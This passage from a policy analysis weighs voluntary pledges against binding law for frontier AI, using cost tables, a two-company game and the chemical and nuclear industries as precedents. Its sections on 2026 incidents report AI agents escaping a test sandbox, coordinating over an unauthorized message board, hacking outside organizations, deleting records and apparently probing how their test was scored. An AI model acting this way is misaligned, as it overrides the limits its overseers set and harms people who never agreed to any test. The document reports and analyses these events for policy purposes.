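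ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety rules to protect passengers unless a serious incident occurred, and required companies to warn passengers of the risks in writing. ICLE credits the law with helping to create an industry that builds reusable rockets and lunar landers. The law probably deserves less credit, since most of those rockets carry satellites and cargo rather than passengers. More importantly, the agency kept its power to license launches and protect people on the ground. Congress let passengers accept a risk to themselves, but the victims of a pathogen designed with a model's help would not have agreed to the risk. For catastrophic risks, the precedent seems to support binding rules.

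### Whether voluntary standards keep up better

When the first White House commitments came out, the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) praised them because voluntary approaches can be "created and refined much faster" than laws. The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* makes a related criticism of the AI Act. It favors the US practice of legislating state by state and sector by sector, which leaves more room to learn from experience. This is an argument for gradual lawmaking and doesn't show that pledges are enough.

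The record on speed is mixed. Companies can move quickly. xAI replaced its February 2025 draft framework by August, and seven of the 12 developers in Zhu's study had revised theirs. Standards bodies are slower. NIST took two years to publish its AI framework after Congress's instruction took effect, and another 18 months to add a profile for generative AI. EU legislators needed more than three years to pass the AI Act after it was proposed. Their 2026 amendments took only about eight months, perhaps because it is much easier to postpone a rule than to improve it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers those changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that the EU only bought itself more time.

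Voluntary standards let a company adopt a better test overnight, but they also let it drop an expensive safeguard just as fast, and Zhu found many weakened or missing commitments in revised frameworks. Developers can answer that they always meant to revise these documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies may change as developers learn more about the risks, and some of the abandoned promises may have been mistakes. But outsiders often can't tell whether a developer is fixing a mistake or backing out of a commitment. SB 53 helps with this by making large developers publish and justify their revisions, without slowing them down much.

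Speed is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to have no statute, because a legislature can set the duty in law and let officials or companies update the details, as the EU does with its code of practice.

### What compliance costs

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it burdens small companies more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a strict draft of the AI Act would cost developers per model. Each compliance figure below is the sum of the estimates in that analysis for internal tests, outside tests and paperwork.

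| Training operations | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Both sides can use these figures because, as a share of investment, the cost is tiny for the largest model but about 19 times higher for the smallest.

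The Future Society's estimate may be low, because the group favored stricter rules and assumed only five extra staff for three to five months. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough testing of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be under 1% of the investment in the largest model. For the smallest, it would be about 13%, which could decide whether a company builds the model.

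Opponents of the AI Act often quote higher cost estimates. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. These figures are for AI systems, so they are weak evidence of what rules for general-purpose models would cost.

Delay can cost a frontier developer much more than paperwork does. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue at about $65 billion. If a two-week delay reduced its sales by 1% during that time, it would lose about $25 million. Sacks predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and there is a precedent in the car industry. According to ICLE, General Motors asked federal regulators in January 2018 to exempt a self-driving car from some safety standards. The regulators took 15 months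 to seek public comment and still hadn't decided when the company withdrew its request in 2020.

A deadline for testing would prevent such a queue. OpenAI has proposed mandatory federal tests before release, with developers free to go ahead if the testers don't finish in time. The drawback, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, is that the requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity, so an understaffed agency would not delay releases but would find few problems.

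### Evidence from products delayed in Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on delays, covering 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. In the EU, 11% of these releases came later than in the US, or not at all. In the UK, the figure was 7%. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation.

The main cause was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, though its data end before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. In the first five months of 2026, the companies didn't delay or withhold any public release in Europe. The study therefore supports the general claim that regulation can keep models from customers, but not the narrower claim that frontier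 safety rules have done so.

Companies' reasons for delaying a launch are also hard to verify. Google, Apple and Meta say they are being prudent, but CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, reports that many European policymakers suspect them of slowing launches to make a political point.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites studies finding that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1% and raised production costs by 0.1 to 0.6%. Small firms bore most of the cost, while large ones gained from the resulting concentration. These effects are modest overall, but they fit the worry about small competitors well.

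### Whether size thresholds protect small developers

Thresholds like those in the state frontier laws remove most of the direct cost. Few companies came near the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reported estimates that only a small number of models had passed it. An alternative is to delay a rule until compliance is cheap. *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes that some regulations take effect only once AI tools can do the compliance work, although a dangerous model might arrive before the tools do.

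A fixed compute threshold protects small companies less each year. Sacks objected in October that Anthropic's draft bill treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models will soon exceed that number supports his objection. But legislators can add a revenue or spending test, as the FRONTIER Act does. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", so on this point he objects to the threshold more than to legislation.

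Thresholds can't protect small companies from indirect costs. A startup that builds on someone else's model loses out if the developer withholds it, even if the startup is exempt. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU. In a survey by The App Association, an industry group, small technology firms in the EU and UK estimated that delayed models and launches cost them on average between €94,000 and €322,000 a year. These losses are self-reported and the group lobbies on the firms' behalf, so the size of the losses is uncertain.

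### Competition with China

Sacks argues that a federal AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) gives evidence that China is close behind. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of building the visible parts of websites and cost roughly 40% less. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights. If US rules made American models late or expensive, customers could switch to a model that US officials could neither test before release nor recall.

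However, China also has binding AI rules, and Kahn notes that some of them, such as those on labeling AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones. Moonshot caught up on this test while working under those rules. Sacks's side can correctly answer that China's security assessments focus largely on content, so Kimi's success doesn't show that a long review of dangerous capabilities would be harmless. But that makes the premise an argument about waiting periods. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't delay a release, whereas the supposedly voluntary US review did when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 for about two weeks.

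### Whether existing law and reputation are enough

ICLE argues that laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already cover most harms from AI, and the suits against OpenAI show that officials are willing to use them. Companies also have reputations to protect. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added safety controls. OpenAI did this about three months before California sued over the break-in.

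Sacks adds that an approval process could weaken liability. US law gives this some support. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked state-law claims about its safety. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it allowed a suit over the label of an approved drug, largely because Congress had not similarly overridden state law for drugs. Congress could likewise keep developers liable after a review of their models. It is unclear whether they would remain liable under the current voluntary review. Policy analyst Juan Londoño asks in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable once the government had given it a green light.

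Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. US transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, about 13 times the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. A company of that size would lose about the same in a lawsuit whether the disaster cost $1 trillion or $13 trillion, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worse one. A small developer would reach the limit of what it can pay at much lower damages.

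Strengthening liability would itself require compulsory law. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. US courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. Anyone who wants liability to replace regulation therefore has a reason to support legislation that makes it easier to sue.

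Supporters of self-regulation can also cite other dangerous industries. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* finds that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. US nuclear operators, for example, set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But the operators also needed federal licenses, so these cases show that voluntary standards can work well alongside strict law, not that they can replace it.

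### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Large developers do try to shape the rules. Anthropic wrote its own bill, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* sets out the federal regime the company prefers. The testing OpenAI proposed could not block a release, which suggests that companies may use their influence to get weak rules as well as rules that burden their rivals.

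Anthropic denies that it wants to exclude competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in August that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers while helping smaller ones, and its co-founder Jack Clark told critics that simple rules with thresholds could benefit "the entire ecosystem" (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*). The revenue thresholds in the state laws support this defense. The Future Society estimates that the cost of computing is a far greater obstacle to new competitors than compliance. If Anthropic is trying to capture Congress, it has not succeeded so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Anthropic's proposals outside the company.

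Voluntary schemes are also open to capture, since leading developers can help write them, as they did with the government's August framework. Sacks himself objected when companies sought relief from antitrust law so they could coordinate a slowdown, accusing them of wanting to "form a cartel". An agreement among leading developers could exclude competitors even without a statute.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) shares Sacks's worry about government power but draws a different conclusion. He argues that official vetting of models invites capture and political favoritism, but he thinks the informal US review may be worse than a formal licensing agency, which would at least have to follow published procedures. He wants Congress to pass a statute limited to significant risks, with checks on the officials who apply it.

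### Which policy each premise supports

| Premise | No new law | No law yet | Disclosure law only | If testing methods matured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immature testing | Weak support, since tests may improve | Strong, if waiting is safe | Strong, since disclosure helps others compare tests | The premise fails |
| Faster revision | Weak | Moderate | Strong, if companies can revise their own plans | Weaker, since settled methods change less often |
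| Cost and rivalry | Moderate | Moderate | Strong, since publishing is cheap and causes little delay | Reviews get faster, but fixed costs remain |
| Existing law and reputation | Strong for ordinary harms, weak for catastrophes | The same | Moderate, since disclosure gives courts and customers evidence | Stronger, since courts could ask whether a developer ran a recognized test |
| Capture | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, since officials have few decisions to influence | Mostly unchanged, though officials would have less discretion |

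A complete case against new law needs the premise about existing law, because the other four show only that regulation has drawbacks and can go wrong. That premise is weakest for catastrophes, which the frontier laws mainly address.

A different weakness in the case for waiting is that its supporters seldom say what evidence would end the wait. The ban on safety rules for space passengers was supposed to be temporary, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently to 2028. ICLE recommends that AI regulations expire unless legislators renew them. A moratorium on regulation could expire the same way, and the law creating it could list the test results or incidents that would end it early.

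## The case for compulsory regulation, premise by premise

For many supporters of regulation, the break-ins of summer 2026 were the kind of incident that should end the wait for a law. Senator Mark Warner argued in September that the country could act without losing the race to China, in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). OpenAI, whose own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, asked California a month later to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. These supporters want different laws, but their arguments mostly rest on the same five premises:

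1. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company that made it.
2. Competition punishes companies that are careful.
3. Pledges don't bind companies that never sign them.
4. Outsiders can't verify what they have no right to inspect.
5. The state can do better.

If the first four premises are true, companies will take too little care and pledges won't fix that. A law is justified only if the fifth is also true, because a government can make things worse.

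### Harm to outsiders

When one party's decision imposes a cost on others, economists call that cost an externality. Suppose a test that costs a developer $10 million would prevent $50 million of expected harm, $4 million of it to the developer and the rest to other people. Running the test would leave society $40 million better off but the developer $6 million worse off. Some developers would run it anyway, but the worry is that others would not.

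The 2026 break-ins are real examples of harm to outsiders. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorized shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. It later added a fourth incident. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target of its exercise, downloading user data in bulk and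 deleting records. Another published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed.

None of the victims had agreed to take part in a test, and they couldn't have demanded better safeguards because they didn't know the tests were happening. The break-ins show that developers' decisions can hurt strangers, but they don't show how severe that harm could be, because the damage was small compared with the catastrophes that frontier laws address.

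By early December, neither company had paid any publicly known penalty for the break-ins, though they faced many inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists investigations of the OpenAI incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California's lawsuit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to Stanciuc, the European Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organizations based in the EU, but it had not opened formal proceedings.

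Criminal law may not reach the companies. To convict someone under the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told the agents to attack a real company. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he wouldn't look to that statute as it stands. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like a criminal indictment.

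Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI and cybersecurity, told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly say it didn't know its agents might do this. That argument seems to suit a negligence claim better than a prosecution, because expecting that an accident may recur isn't the same as intending it. In a related point about the word "rogue", Nguyen and colleagues say they think investigators who concentrate on the models' behavior will write the company's defense for it, and that they should examine how managers set up the tests instead.

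The externality is partial, because the companies also faced lawyers' fees and bad publicity, and OpenAI paused training. Five months is a short time for a legal system to act, but a company that expected in July to pay no fine by December would have been right.

### Why careful companies can lose

Even if every developer wanted to be careful, competition could stop them. A simple game with two companies shows how. Each company starts with 10 and decides whether to test its model before release. Three things can then change its total:

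- Testing costs a company 2.
- If only one company skips its test, it releases sooner and takes 3 from its rival.
- Each company that skips causes expected harm that costs both companies 2, for example by damaging the industry's reputation.

Suppose Company A skips the test and Company B runs it. A gains 3 from B and loses 2 to the harm it causes, which leaves it with 11. B pays 2 for the test, loses 3 to A and loses 2 to the same harm, which leaves it with 3.

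| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **A skips** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B tests, A can raise its total from 8 to 11 by skipping. If B skips, A can raise its total from 3 to 6 by skipping too. A therefore gains 3 by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 6 each, although both would rather have 8. Counting harm to the public, which the table leaves out, would show a worse result for society but wouldn't change either company's choice.

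A penalty can change the choice only if its size times the chance of detection exceeds 3. A penalty of 4 is enough if an inspector catches every company that skips, but if the inspector catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 30, which is three times what the company started with. A government can therefore make up for modest fines by inspecting more, but it can make up for fewer inspections with larger fines only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it has.

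The same arithmetic shows why penalty caps matter. The state frontier laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. If skipping a test is worth $25 million to a developer, that fine won't deter it even if the state catches every violation. The EU can fine a company with $65 billion in turnover up to $1.95 billion, which would deter the same developer if the chance of paying it were more than about 1.3%.

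Opponents of regulation can use this game too. A company's gain from skipping the test is the cost of the test, plus the business it gains or keeps, minus the harm it brings on itself, or 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. If lawsuits or angry customers raised that harm above 5, the company would do better to test even without a regulator.

Companies also face this choice more than once. Suppose A and B promise to test every model, and each will stop testing permanently if it catches the other skipping a test. A company that cheats gains 3 in the first round but gets 6 instead of 8 in every later one. It does at least as well by keeping the promise if it values each round at least 60% as much as the one before. A pledge between two patient companies could work if each can see whether the other tested. It would probably fail if one of them believed that its next model would decide the race, since that company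 would then care little about later rounds.

The numbers are invented, and developers don't always follow the incentives. Anthropic, for example, delayed a training run in November while its rivals carried on. But a rule gives little protection if it works only when every company is willing to lose money.

### What happened when chemical companies regulated themselves

Other industries have tried to solve this problem with pledges. The best-studied case is Responsible Care, which the main US association of chemical manufacturers adopted in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the failings of others.

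Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which contained more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to run programs and employ specialists but didn't say how much pollution they had to cut. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so when King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

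King and Lenox compared members with non-members using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. They then checked whether each plant released more or less than that, and how the difference changed over time.

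Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the program did harm. They were more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after 1990, but members did not.

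One possible explanation is that companies with poor records joined to hide behind the program's good name. Another is that members made less effort once joining had taken some of the pressure off them. Both behaviors are easier when outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones.

Members in the study may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their releases more carefully. The study also didn't measure worker safety or emergency planning, which the codes covered. In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) had similarly found that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems, in which each company benefits when the others make the effort.

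This is good evidence for premise 4, because a program without outside checks failed to make its members improve faster. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because the companies that stayed out improved at least as fast as those that joined, so they weren't the main problem. Premise 3 still has some support, though, since members owned only about a third of the plants, and Nash points out that a company can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits without joining.

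Companies that stay out of a voluntary program are probably more dangerous in AI than in pollution control. Pollution adds up across thousands of plants, so a program that covers a third of them can still do a third of the good. But one careless AI developer is enough to make a catastrophe possible. If nine developers test whether their models help with biological weapons and a tenth doesn't, a terrorist could use the tenth developer's model.

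AI safety frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care codes in that each company sets its own targets, and studies have found AI pledges similarly vague. Basta, writing in the trade press, praises Responsible Care for later adding mandatory compliance and audits. King and Lenox saw the beginnings of these changes and thought they might make the program work. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against pledges that nobody outside the company checks than against the White House accord of September 2026, which at least promises an external auditor.

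### Nuclear operators and their regulator

US nuclear operators had more success with their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who published a detailed study of the institute in 1994, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Unlike the chemical study, Rees's case study has no group of non-members for comparison.

The institute works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice given the commission its assessment of an operator. The commission could then make its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators knew that the commission might step in if they ignored the institute's inspectors.

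The nuclear industry had another advantage besides its regulator. It had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a rival. We therefore can't tell from the nuclear case how much of the success came from the regulator and how much from the limited competition.

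Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which should make an industry body easier to run, but they compete much harder than nuclear operators did. That competition makes it doubtful that an institute of AI developers could match the nuclear institute's success, even with a regulator behind it. Without a regulator, it would be closer to the chemical association.

### Inspection by permission

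Outsiders have been able to investigate the 2026 break-ins mainly because the companies let them. Two METR employees and an investigator from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They concentrated on one week in July. OpenAI could redact their report, though METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

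A commenter on the report's LessWrong version called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The commenter suggested requiring such access by law for incidents above a certain severity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

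Anthropic gave METR better terms. Their agreement runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. But both sides must consent to an extension, and Anthropic was free not to sign at all. The developers that most need inspecting are probably not the ones most willing to sign such agreements.

Companies can also mislead the public without meaning to. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Its first search had also missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. The July statement therefore gave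 too low a count of the incidents and too mild an account of their cause.

A right to inspect would not have fixed this by itself. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for more. A government inspector with full access but no comparable tools might have found nothing.

### Whether regulators know enough

The state can bind every company that sells in its market, demand records and impose penalties, and no pledge can do all of that. It is harder to establish whether the state would use these powers well. Officials usually know less about frontier models than the people who build them, and the EU's AI Office has only a small team working on AI safety.

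The METR investigation suggests that small teams can achieve a lot. Three people with six days of access worked out that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The team was short of time and access more than staff. But its members were unusually skilled, and a government would have to compete with AI companies to hire people like them.

But regulators may not need to know as much as the companies do. In the nuclear industry, the institute did much of the detailed inspection, backed by the commission's power to enforce. King and Lenox suggest that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", who could work for a government, a certification firm or even a campaign group. AI developers have no industry body that inspects its members and reports the worst of them to a regulator, so a legislature would have to create one or license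 private verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Government testing can also go wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, separate from Anthropic's four incidents. A law that gave agencies powerful unreleased models would need to set security rules for the agencies as well.

### False assurance

Official approval can make people trust a model more than they should. Anthropic's checks before release did not show that its models would behave as badly as they did in the break-ins, and a government using similar tests could have approved them. Anthropic has since added tests for that behavior but thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

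Whether an imperfect test does more good than harm depends on how people react to it. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a required test catches six of them. The other four reach the market with official approval. If that approval makes companies and customers so much less careful that each of the four becomes three times as likely to cause a disaster, the total risk equals that of 12 dangerous models without a test, and the public is worse off. If the likelihood only doubles, the total equals that of eight, and the test still helps.

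Reporting rules can mislead people in a similar way. Pho found that California said the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A resident who took the lack of a required report as good news would therefore have been mistaken.

Voluntary programs have this problem too. King and Lenox warn that an industry code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look like careful ones. But people probably trust a government's approval more than an industry's, so a bad official test is more dangerous than a bad pledge. One remedy is for the agency to publish what it tested and found, without declaring the model safe. Another is to keep the company liable after its model passes the test.

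### Foreign and open-weight models

A US law can't make a company test a model that it trains and uses abroad. In the two-company game, suppose B skips testing because its country doesn't require it. If A's country forces A to test, A gets 3 instead of 6. The country still gains overall if the test prevents more than 3 in harm to its residents that neither company would have paid for. The objection is therefore strong when a rule costs a lot of business and prevents little harm, and much weaker when the harm could be catastrophic.

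A legislature can reduce the disadvantage by applying the rule to every model sold in the country, as the EU does. B then has to test as well or give up that market.

This doesn't work for open-weight models. Once a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, and no authority can recover every copy. A law can still stop domestic companies from hosting or selling the model, but a determined criminal will run a private copy. Voluntary pledges leave the same gap, since a developer that ignores another country's laws is unlikely to keep promises made to that country.

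Compulsory tests may still help against open models by giving a warning, but only if domestic developers reach dangerous capabilities before open models do. Their tests can then show officials what open models may soon be able to do, which would give hospitals and power companies some time to prepare.

### Abuse of a blocking power

Critics of the 2026 US review warn that a government with the power to block dangerous models can also hold a model back to punish its maker or help a rival. The threat alone may be enough to win an unrelated favor from the maker, and outsiders might never learn of it.

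Supporters of a statute can reply that the government already used such a power in June, when it took two Anthropic models offline under export control law. They can add that a new law could at least include procedural safeguards, as the FRONTIER Act would. This reply is good but incomplete. A government that stretches an old law risks losing in court, and a clear new power would remove much of that risk, so officials might use it more often.

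Dividing the power to block a model between an independent evaluator and an official would make it harder to abuse. The evaluator would have to find a danger before the official could act, so a politician who wanted to punish a company would first need a technical expert to agree. This would slow the response, which could matter if the danger were real. The evaluator could also miss a danger that intelligence agencies know about but can't share.

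A legislature could also leave out the power to block releases. A duty to test, a right of entry for inspectors, and court-imposed fines would address premises 2, 3 and 4 if the fines and the chance of detection were large enough. Officials would have fewer ways to favor one company over another, but they could not stop a company from releasing a model after its own tests showed that the model could help terrorists build a biological weapon.
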